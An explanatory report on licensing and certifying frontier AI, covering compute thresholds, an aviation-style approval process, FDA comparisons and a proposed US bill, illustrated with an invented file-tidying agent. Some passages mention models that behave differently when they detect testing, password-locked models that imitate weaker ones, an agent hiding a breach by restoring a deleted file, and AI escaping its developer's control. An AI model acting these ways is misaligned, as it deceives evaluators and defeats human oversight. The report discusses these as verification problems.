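# Licensing and Shared Safety Infrastructure for Frontier AI, and What They Can Assure About Reliable Behaviour

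## What do licensing, certification and reliability mean for frontier AI?

Licensing frontier AI means that a company must get permission from a public authority before it trains or releases one of the most capable AI models, or that the organisations that check these models must hold a permit themselves. Governments license drivers, doctors and nuclear plants in the same way. Researchers suggested licensing for frontier AI in 2023, and by 2026 members of the US Congress had drafted bills with elements of it. Other proposals call for shared safety infrastructure, which includes test methods, evaluators, standards, secure access and incident records that serve many developers and regulators. Both kinds of proposal depend on whether anyone can show that a model reliably stays within the limits its developer or user sets, and on who would vouch for that.

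### Which models count as frontier models

A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Beyond that, definitions differ. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) apply the term to highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks) which "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they propose apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. They also concede that their wording is too imprecise for a regulation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model can stop qualifying as it ages. *A Frugal AI Framework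 for India* (2026) compares the competing definitions and finds no agreed one.

A law needs a threshold that a company can check in advance, so legislators have turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The *FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill that Representative Obernolte drafted in July 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10,000 such chips would take about a year to perform 10^26.

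*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why regulators accept compute as an imperfect stand-in for capability. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, which tends to go with greater capability. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Cloud providers can confirm the figure without seeing trade secrets. And because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect small firms.

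But compute is only loosely linked to risk. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to reach frontier capabilities below a legal threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using far more compute when the model answers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, and concludes that thresholds may work best as a cheap first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler recommend the same use. By their reasoning, efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold over time, though other considerations favour raising it. The FRONTIER Act would let the responsible official, an Under Secretary of Commerce, raise its threshold but not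 lower it.

### Licence, certificate, audit and accreditation

A licence is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. When an authority grants one only after judging evidence from required tests, as with new medicines, the arrangement is called approval regulation.

A certificate is a formal statement by a named body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated requirement. It does not grant permission. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, reserves "certification" for statements by a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. If a company vouches for itself, the result is a "declaration", even if it hires a consultant, so long as it controls the consultant's work. The standard counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties, because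 they represent users, so a government's own approval is not a certificate in this strict sense. For AI, a wider sense that includes government approval is more useful, since public agencies are among the candidates to do the certifying.

An audit means gathering information and judging how far something meets requirements fixed beforehand. It may end in a certificate or only in a report. Accreditation is a formal statement that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial.

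| | Who issues it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A public authority | The activity is unlawful |
| Certificate | Usually an independent certifying body | The activity stays lawful, unless a law or contract demands the certificate |
| Audit report | An auditor, often one that the company chooses and pays | Outsiders must rely on the company's word; a penalty follows only where a law requires the audit |
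| Accreditation | An accreditation body, whose authority may come from government, contracts or the market | The checker may still work, but regulators and customers may not accept its findings |

Each of the first three can exist without the others. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, holds a certificate for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*). That certificate covers how the company protects information, not whether Claude follows instructions. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House that provides for outside audits but involves no licence. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praised this feature because developers remain free to pick their auditor.

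The ISO/IEC standard describes a certificate as conveying "assurance" that stated requirements have been met, and adds that this assurance does not by itself create a legal guarantee. To interpret an AI certificate, a reader therefore needs to know what the stated requirements were.

### What a government could license

Proposals attach the permission to five different things:

- The developer: under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not build, release or run a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee, a light form of control closer to registration.
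- The training run: *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would authorise only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky systems.
- The release: Anderljung and colleagues discuss a licence for deploying a frontier model, and potentially for developing one.
- The user: people would pass a short course and an examination, as drivers do, before a provider could give them access to the most capable models.
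- The verifier: the FRONTIER Act would require a licence from the Department of Commerce for every independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body that assesses AI developers or their models.

The choice of what to license limits what a licence can establish about a model's behaviour. An authority that licenses a training run can examine the developer's plans, security and past record, but not what the model does, because the model isn't finished. A release licence can rest on tests of the actual model, but it comes too late to prevent harm from models that a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues stress this gap when they argue for auditing whole companies. Licences for users and verifiers certify people and organisations, so any effect they have on safety is indirect.

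### Reliability as a probability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what is required of it under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of uses. Nobody can check a claim that a model is "reliable" unless it includes those conditions and the period or number of uses.

Reliability involves probability because language models are partly random, so the same request can produce different results. This is a bigger problem for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a file system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task. Users want more than consistency, because an agent that fails every time is also consistent.

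Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy the files in a folder called Reports and change nothing else on the computer. "Change only this folder" is a behavioural constraint, a limit on what the model may do. To turn this instruction into a testable claim, someone must specify the version of the agent, its tools, the kind of task, what counts as a breach and how often a breach may occur. The claim might then be: "Given ordinary office tasks and these file permissions, this version of the agent creates, alters, moves or deletes a file outside the named folder in at most one task in 1,000." A tester can use statistics to decide how many such tasks to set the agent, then record every file operation and count the breaches.

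The number of tasks matters as much as the breach rate. If the agent breaches the limit in one task in 1,000 and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is about 10% over 100 tasks and about 63% over 1,000. A rate that would satisfy a private user could be unacceptable to a company that runs the agent all day.

The tester also has to check what the agent does throughout the task, as well as the final state of the computer. An agent could commit a breach by deleting a file elsewhere, then restore the file before the task ends. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole course of a task for this reason, and treats safety separately, as the probability of a violation. An agent that stops to ask a human for help has not finished its task but has kept within its limits, a distinction that a single success rate would hide.

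A developer can also set the computer to block any change outside Reports. The claim then covers the model and this restriction together, and it may be much easier to support, provided the agent cannot get around the restriction.

Reliability assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in such a claim. A safety case is a document in which a developer sets these out as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Unlike a bridge or a brake, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently from how it behaves in use. If it does, the tester has measured the rate under the wrong conditions, however many tasks the test included.

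### Ordinary reliability and catastrophic risk

Licensing proposals mostly address catastrophic risk, not ordinary failures such as an agent deleting the wrong files, which might waste a user's afternoon or cost a company a good deal of money. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user. According to The Business Times article *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, Anthropic has drafted its own bill with the same figures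 and similar causes. That bill would allow the government to block a release because of such a risk, but not for unreliability alone.

The case for treating the two separately rests on whether anyone can pay for the damage afterwards. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article published in Common Dreams in October 2026, points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe, so the article calls for licensing and testing beforehand. The argument is much weaker for a mangled folder, because refunds, contracts and lawsuits work in that case.

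Even a sound licence under such a law could therefore give a customer little information about a model's everyday behaviour. The test in the FRONTIER Act is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each, and the Act sets no maximum failure rate. Proposals for auditing can be broader. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine both deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, including errors from an "unreliable performance profile".

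The boundary is blurry, though. An AI system's tendency to exceed the user's instructions is a nuisance when it is handling a folder of reports but could be disastrous when it is controlling a power grid. Evidence about small breaches therefore bears on large ones. However, testers can count small breaches but have no comparable series of catastrophes to count, so any estimate of a catastrophe's probability has to rely much more on argument.

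### Compliance and adequacy

Most checks now under discussion start from a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out its risk thresholds, its tests and the safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of twelve companies that had published one by May 2025. These frameworks typically deal with catastrophic risks.

An outsider can check whether a developer does what its framework says (a compliance audit) or whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough for the risk (an adequacy assessment). A developer with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit every year. Suppose a framework promised that the file-tidying agent would go through 100 test tasks before release. The compliance auditor would look for records of the 100 tasks. The adequacy assessor would check whether 100 tasks could reveal a breach that happens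 once in 1,000, and whether the tasks resembled real work.

Adequacy is harder to judge than compliance because the assessor needs a standard from outside the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses its own scoring scheme, and gave one developer 25% for third-party validation of its risk models because only the developer's own staff had approved them. Another assessor might weigh that differently. An auditor checking compliance can rely more on the text of the framework, but still has to interpret a lot when its promises are vague.

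The FRONTIER Act would require both checks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary on the bill, a third-party auditor would certify that a large developer follows its published framework, while a licensed IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The compliance auditor would have to be competent and have no financial stake in the developer, but would not need a licence.

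## How would a licence to train or release a frontier model work?

Calls to license AI reached the US Senate in the spring of 2023. In April Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told one committee that "we need a licensing regime". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before another committee on 16 May. In written answers to the senators, quoted by Salvador (2024) in *Certified Safe*, he supported licensing requirements and "pre-deployment risk assessments" of a kind "common in safety-critical and other high-risk contexts". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who appeared at the same hearing, wanted a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, later examined that comparison.

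In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards, and suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations with the cost. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for a licensing law that September. A developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting to hold a licence, and a new oversight body could audit applicants. As worded, the licence covers a company and its procedures, so a company could hold one without proving anything about a particular model. Libertarian writers soon objected to licensing and preferred self-regulation or liability law. Calls for licences and for tests before harm occurs have continued, including in the Common Dreams article of October 2026.

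Most of these calls did not specify a procedure. A working scheme needs rules for what a company files, who reads it and which results lead to a refusal.

### An aviation-style licence, step by step

*Certified Safe*, which Salvador wrote as an undergraduate at Harvard, sets out such a procedure in detail. He borrowed most of it from type certification, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for approving a new aircraft design before a manufacturer may produce and sell it. For concreteness, he imagines a "Federal AI Administration" inside the Department of Energy. Its process would apply to any model a company plans to train with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold no model had passed when Salvador wrote. For most projects, the regulator would appoint a certification board made up of independent machine-learning experts, the regulator's own senior inspectors and officials,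 and any consultants the board asks for.

| Phase | What the developer supplies | Who decides | What a favourable decision allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | A report of the compute it plans to use | The regulator | Entry into the process, or exemption from it |
| Before training | An application for training authorisation | The board checks it and the regulator grants it | Training on the stated terms |
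| Training | Test results at intervals, a plan for the final tests, and the finished model | The regulator, with the developer, settles the requirements; the board may pause training | Formal testing |
| Showing and finding compliance | Test data, arguments and full access to the model | The board judges them and the regulator issues the approval | Release under stated conditions |
| After release | Incident reports and further test results | The regulator | Continued use |

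A developer wants to build Heron, an office agent that tidies files on customers' computers. Heron and its numbers are invented, but the rules are Salvador's.

The developer first talks informally with the regulator about the design and which features it could later show to be safe. It then reports that it will use 3 × 10^26 operations, which brings Heron into the process. Heron might have been included even if the plan had been slightly below the threshold, because the regulator could also include smaller models with a new architecture or other unusual features. A dishonest developer could report too little compute. Salvador considers this the easiest kind of evasion to catch, since only a few data centres can handle such a run and the spending is hard to hide.

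The developer then applies for training authorisation. It describes Heron's architecture, its training data and where it will run, and gives a timetable for the training. It forecasts Heron's scores on standard tests at several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and gives a range of acceptable error for each forecast. It can base these forecasts on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models that relate compute to performance. The developer also lists its safety measures and shows that the data centre can protect Heron from theft, with stronger protection for a model that it expects to be more capable.

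The board has no evidence about Heron's behaviour yet, because Heron doesn't exist. It could still turn the application down if it cannot verify the reasoning behind the forecasts, if the data centre isn't secure enough for a model of the predicted ability, or if the promised safeguards are not in place. The developer also has a reason to forecast honestly, since overestimating Heron's ability means paying for unnecessary protection, while underestimating it risks a pause in the middle of an expensive training run.

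Suppose the developer forecast that Heron would score 40 to 50% on a programming test a third of the way through training, but it scores 70%. The developer must now revise its later forecasts and may have to tighten security. Salvador would let the board halt training in extreme cases, such as when a partly trained model already matches the best in the world and is likely to improve much more. The board could also halt training if an application with the new forecasts would probably have been rejected. These measures can apply even if nobody has shown that Heron has done anything harmful, because it has exceeded the assumptions under which the regulator let training begin.

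While Heron trains, the regulator and the developer write the documents on which its release will depend. The regulator leads on the "certification basis", a list of requirements that Heron must meet. The developer leads on a plan of experiments, which includes at least one way to show that Heron meets each requirement. In aviation, such lists can be very exact. One FAA rule requires a twin-engined airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the take-off surface. Another requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. When a design has features that the general rules don't cover, the FAA adds special conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them.

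These special conditions could include behavioural constraints. In Salvador's example, a model turns out during training to be able to navigate the internet by itself. The regulator might then require it to reliably follow robots.txt files, in which website owners state which pages automated visitors may access. Salvador does not quantify "reliably". For Heron, the regulator might use the earlier limit for such an agent, at most one breach of the named folder in 1,000 tasks.

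Salvador wants each requirement to come with an accurate test of whether a model meets it, and the whole list to be sufficient for a safe release. He also warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety, because a model may meet every one and still fail in a way that nobody listed, so he suggests that early lists lean towards general principles. That is sensible, but a principle is harder to test than a numerical limit, so the first licences would depend more on the board's judgement than aircraft certificates do.

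After training, the developer runs the experiments in the plan, using methods that bring out the worst behaviour a user could get from the model. If a requirement is too broad for a single test, the developer would write something like a safety case, breaking the claim that the model meets the requirement into smaller claims until each has evidence behind it. The regulator watches some experiments, repeats others without announcing which, and can add its own tests. The regulator has full access to the model, including its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

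Suppose the developer reports two breaches of the folder limit in 4,000 tasks. The regulator repeats the experiment with 2,000 fresh tasks and counts nine breaches, well above the permitted rate. The board can ask for more evidence or conclude that Heron in its present form cannot meet the requirement. If the board reaches that conclusion, the developer may retrain Heron, but must then repeat a large sample of the earlier tests. Alternatively, the developer may ask for a narrower release, in which Heron runs only on computers that block changes outside the named folder. The approval would then cover Heron only when it is used with the block. Salvador expects that developers will often prefer the narrower release.

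Even if Heron satisfies every item, the board still meets to judge the evidence as a whole. The regulator then issues a "model deployment card" that lists the permitted uses and conditions, and any other deployment is illegal. After release, the developer reports incidents and cooperates in further tests with the newest techniques, while inspectors check that the safeguards remain in use. The regulator can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the certificate. Salvador sees no need for regular renewal, so it is important to decide which later changes to a model should end its approval.

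### Where the scheme is weakest

Salvador grades the difficulties of his scheme as "shallow", "blurry" or "deep", and two of the five deep difficulties concern what the licence means. Regulators do not know how to write a list of requirements that together make a model ready for release. When he wrote in 2024, developers also could not reliably show that a model met each requirement. He writes that certification "will lose its bite" if nobody solves these problems.

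Another serious problem is that a company might win approval for one model and deploy a different one, or quietly use an uncertified copy inside the firm. Researchers have shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model so that it imitates a weaker one until someone enters the password. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with "defeat devices" that cut emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. In 2015, regulators found out because an employee told them, against his supervisors' instructions. Salvador therefore recommends legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and technical checks that the model under test is the one the company trained and will release.

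The compute threshold would also become outdated. Salvador cites a forecast that training a model with the capabilities the threshold implied in 2024 would cost about $1 million by 2028, down from more than $150 million. The regulator would then have reason both to lower the threshold, to catch cheap but dangerous models, and to raise it, to keep its workload manageable. He suggests several tiers, with little more than reporting required at the bottom and the full process at the top. The remaining deep problem he identifies is delay, which could cause the United States to lose its lead over other countries.

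### A release gate built up over time

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield describes a scheme that also ends with a regulator deciding on release. Salvador's phases are stages that a single model passes through, while Belfield's four phases describe how a set of rules might develop over the years, with each rule growing out of a duty to give the government information.

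The first duty is to notify the government before a frontier training run. Over time, the developer might also have to submit a safety case for the run, and eventually wait for the regulator's approval, as operators already do before rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The second duty is to report on security, which could later become a duty to meet binding standards. In the third phase, data centres would report how customers use their chips, to prevent large training runs from being carried out in secret. To check for undeclared runs without seeing the computation, an auditor might send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for such a run.

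Developers would first share their own safety results. Later, independent bodies such as government AI safety institutes would test the models. Finally, regulators could use that evidence to decide whether to authorise release. If the evidence was insufficient, they could require more tests, further training or stronger safeguards.

Belfield relies more on independent testers than Salvador does, which gives the developer less opportunity to choose favourable experiments. But he doesn't have the regulator and developer agree on a list of requirements beforehand. The regulator would ask whether the model and its safeguards are "acceptably safe and secure", and Heron's developer could not know in advance whether one breach in 1,000 tasks would be acceptable. With a firm standard, the developer knows what to aim for, but the regulator has less room to respond to a danger that nobody foresaw.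 Salvador tries to combine a clear target with some of that flexibility by including a final board meeting.

The schemes also differ in how they make developers take part. Salvador relies mainly on fines and on the power to withhold or withdraw approval. Belfield adds control over hardware. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate the chips it needs for a frontier training run. A government can therefore put pressure on a company before the company has a model to ban, but only as long as frontier models need large concentrations of advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed that need.

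### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell examine the conditions under which any such scheme can work. They stress that approval regulation combines compulsory testing with a veto. A government can have either without the other. A 2023 US executive order, for instance, required developers to report certain test results but gave no official the power to refuse a release based on them.

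The combination leads companies to test more, because the regulator usually sets a higher standard for release than they would. A drug company also has a strong reason not to anger the regulator over one product, because it will need approval for a stream of others. Salvador thinks the same is true of AI developers, since newer models overtake theirs within about a year. He suggests that aircraft makers depend less on constant new approvals, which may help explain why Boeing was willing to mislead the FAA about the 737 MAX.

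Most of Carpenter and Ezell's other conditions are harder for AI to meet. They developed these conditions for medicines, but the conditions are also a fair test of the comparisons with aircraft and nuclear power.

The FDA approves a molecule that will be the same next year as it was in the trials, and the FAA approves an aircraft design in much the same way. A model is easier to alter. Its developer or a customer can train it further, or connect it to software that gives it new abilities, and either step can change the risk. Regulators would have to decide when an altered model counts as new. They would also struggle to pool evidence. The FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but two companies that both use Heron may have set it up so differently that an incident at one is weak evidence about the other.

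An unreleased model can also be dangerous, because a thief can copy the file and run it, whereas a failed drug is unlikely to be stolen and used. This is a strong argument for controlling training as well as release, and the comparison with nuclear power works best for training. Critics of the comparison object that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software. Belfield grants that this may be true of a finished model but not of its training, for which he expected the largest data centres to need about five gigawatts of power by 2030, roughly the output of the largest nuclear plants. Inspectors can find a site that large. Once the weights have leaked, there is no comparable site to inspect, so nuclear regulation is a much less useful guide after training.

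**A known use.** Carpenter and Ezell don't list a known use as a separate condition, but much of what they describe depends on it. A company tests a drug in people with a particular disease, which limits the harms that the regulator must look for. The FAA has separate rules for transport aeroplanes and helicopters, and a reactor generates power at one site. A frontier model has no such specific purpose, and users may ask it for a poem, a legal contract or help with a virus. Salvador proposes approving a model for a stated setting, such as internal use by trusted employees or public access through a website. That determines who can use the model and how they reach it, but it hardly limits what people ask of a public chatbot. The approach works better for a product like Heron, which has a narrow job and a small set of tools.

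**Risks that tests can measure.** Drug regulators know which harms to test for. For liver damage, for instance, they have decades of research, standard measurements and statistics, and trials large enough to estimate how often it occurs. For commercial space launches, the FAA caps the expected number of casualties from several hazards at 0.0001 per launch. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. Experts cannot give a probability to some of the disasters they can name, and there are others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI with the stress tests that US regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those regulators failed to imagine a severe enough fall in house prices.

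This objection is strongest for catastrophic risk. A limit like Heron's can feasibly be tested with samples as large as a drug trial's, although Heron, unlike a drug, can detect that it is being tested.

Salvador replies that a regulator may not need exact probabilities. It could require a developer to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided the risk is not plainly unacceptable to begin with. Nuclear regulators offer a partial precedent, since they require operators to submit safety cases before they build and run a plant. But a safety case depends on how well the system is understood. Nuclear engineers can use well-understood physics to predict how a reactor will respond when a pump fails, while AI developers often cannot explain why a model did what it did.

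A new drug passes through registered trials, hospitals and ethics committees, so a company can't easily conceal that a test took place. AI companies run tests on their own computers and have reasons to keep the details private. Regulators might see only some of the tests, or might see the original model but not a later version. Supervision also takes many people. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners across US government agencies, and Salvador reports that the FAA's certification service has over 1,400 staff. He adds that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government. However, few companies can afford a frontier training run, so an AI regulator would have far fewer applicants than the FDA.

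Even the agencies held up as models have a mixed record. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Salvador emphasises that US commercial aviation had only two deaths after 2010, in figures up to 2022, but pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control deserve much of the credit for that, along with type certification. The figure also excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people on foreign airlines in an aircraft that the FAA had certified. If a company could mislead the FAA about a physical machine, after decades of practice on both sides, a new regulator would have to expect the same with software.

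Nuclear power also raises the concern that licensing can hold back an industry. Critics blame approval rules for slowing the construction of US reactors. Salvador takes this criticism seriously but notes that stagnant electricity generation may also have contributed to the industry's decline.

### Designs that could still work

Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to an "FDA for AI". Tests and restrictions are difficult to enforce, and there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think approval regulation could still develop out of lighter rules, though they do not endorse a finished design. Regulators would learn from registration, reporting and incident records how to define a model and which tests predict trouble, and they could be given a veto once the evidence supported it.

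The FDA developed in roughly this way. A 1906 law allowed the federal government to inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not to block them beforehand. Congress required review before sale in 1938 and proof that a drug worked in 1962. Over the same period, scientists improved clinical trials and statistics, without which the FDA would have had little evidence for deciding which drugs to block. Later the FDA accepted substitute measures in some fields, such as tumour growth instead of patient survival. Substitute measures might also help with AI, but researchers would first have to show, not assume, that small, frequent breaches in testing predict rare and serious ones.

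Carpenter and Ezell also allow for licensing more than a model's release. A regulator could require approval for large training runs, for significant changes to a finished model, or for the operation of the data centres that train and store models. It might also approve the companies that deploy a model, because they often choose the safeguards. However, these companies usually know less about the model than its developer does and have fewer means to test it. Rules in one country would not be enough, since a dangerous model can spread from a country with weaker rules. Approval can also work alongside liability law and professional standards, as it does in medicine.

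The strongest argument against waiting comes from the same history. The law of 1938 followed the deaths of more than 100 people who had taken Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. Its maker had tested it for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. Learning gradually from accidents is tolerable when society can survive them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst risks from AI may not allow this and may call for strict rules from the start.

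A government that accepts this argument still has to choose where to begin. Salvador would allow a first version that requires approval only for release, and would add training authorisation once models become more attractive to thieves. Belfield begins with training runs and security and leaves the release decision until last. His order better suits what regulators can check, since they can verify a data centre's locks and chip use more easily than a claim about how a model will behave. But until that last stage, companies could release models on their own judgement. Salvador mentions a cheap stopgap in which the regulator accepts the company's test records as true and bases its decision on them alone. He thinks even this could encourage companies to test more, but the decision would be only as reliable as the records.

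## What would a certificate cover, and when would it lapse?

Heron, the invented office agent, combines a trained model with a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each task), permission to move files on the customer's computer and, in the narrower release, a program that blocks changes outside the named folder. A certifier could vouch for any of these parts, for the company that built Heron, or for that company's safety framework, and the customer would learn something different in each case.

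| What the certificate covers | What Heron's customer would learn | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its staff, security and procedures meet a standard | How often Heron breaches the folder limit |
| The safety framework | The company has a sound plan for catastrophic risk, or follows the plan it has | Ordinary failures, which such plans rarely address |
| The model's behaviour | One version kept to the limit at a measured rate in tests | Behaviour with other tools, prompts or safeguards |
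| The deployed system | The model, tools, file block and monitoring together keep to the limit | Any installation with a different set-up |

A certificate for the deployed system comes closest to what the customer wants to know, but would go out of date fastest. A company might keep the same security procedures for a year while it changes Heron's prompt every week.

A certificate for the framework would last longer but give less assurance about how a model will behave. It might rest on an assessment like *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. A high score would mean that the company had a thorough plan, but not that its next model would follow instructions.

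The FRONTIER Act calls for a signed certification in each of its two checks, but neither certifies a model's behaviour. In the compliance audit, the lead auditor certifies the results. In the adequacy assessment, a senior IVO official certifies that the report is accurate and complete, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that it followed the regulations. In the report, the IVO must judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, so a model's test results would only be evidence for that judgement.

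### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers because of the kind of company they are. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced, general AI models. The law could still require tests of models as part of addressing all the company's risky activities.

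They argue, in part, that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It beat other frontier models in mathematics and coding without a massive increase in training compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in those subjects, though its training compute almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold in a California bill of that year. Measuring training compute also requires decisions that a company could exploit. For instance, a law has to specify whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint.

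Their other argument is more relevant to certificates, because it concerns risks that no test of a single model would reveal. A company might fail to vet new employees, let a rival state steal a powerful algorithm, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is weaker but has some. "There is no such thing as a safe model per se," they write. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

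A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators in banking, bankruptcy and labour law already have ways to look through such arrangements, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Dangerous abilities might also spread to companies too small for the law to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, but maintain that the leading developers would still need rules of their own.

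Defenders of model-based rules can reply that an outdated definition should be updated rather than abandoned. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the definition of a frontier model to change as capabilities and efficiency improve. It points out that the EU AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and allows the European Commission to amend the Act's thresholds. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) defend the compute threshold as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. This is a good answer to the complaint about compute, but not to the argument about risks outside the model.

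A careful company can still release a model that behaves worse than the one before it, so a certificate for the company gives customers weak evidence about any particular version. It makes sense to hold the company responsible, since it controls security, testing and updates, but a claim about reliable behaviour still has to name the version and the set-up.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such combinations are worth considering, but warn that they bring back some of the problems of measuring compute.

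### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The bill, H.R. 9925, dates from 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. An IVO would have to judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls this the benchmark for IVO assessment.

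Suppose two IVOs assess Heron. The numbers here are invented. Both read the same test results, expect Heron to bring $20 billion of benefits in a year, and estimate that the worst plausible accident would cost $5 trillion. The first IVO puts the chance of that accident at 1 in 10,000 a year, so the expected loss is $500 million and Heron passes easily. The second puts the chance at 1 in 200, so the expected loss is $25 billion and Heron fails.

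Each IVO has had to judge how well small breaches in an office predict a disaster elsewhere, because there are no past catastrophes to count. Neither has made an error or ignored a test.

They could also disagree about the benefits. Suppose they compromise on a chance of 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $5 billion. The first IVO counts everything customers gain from Heron, which is still $20 billion. The second subtracts what those customers would have gained anyway from agents already on sale, which leaves $4 billion, so the two IVOs again reach opposite verdicts. The bill's definition doesn't settle which calculation is right, what period it should cover, or whether an assessor may give extra weight to a loss society couldn't recover from.

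The test could also, oddly, require weaker safeguards for a highly profitable model than for a less popular one. With benefits of $20 billion, Heron could pass with an expected loss of $19 billion, while an equally dangerous but less useful model would fail. The people who benefit may also differ from those who bear the risk.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a test method in law, so that verifiers can improve their methods as the science develops. The Under Secretary of Commerce could narrow the disagreement by setting minimum requirements for assessments, including a rule on how to count benefits. That would probably settle the dispute over the $20 billion and $4 billion figures, but it would do much less to resolve disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe.

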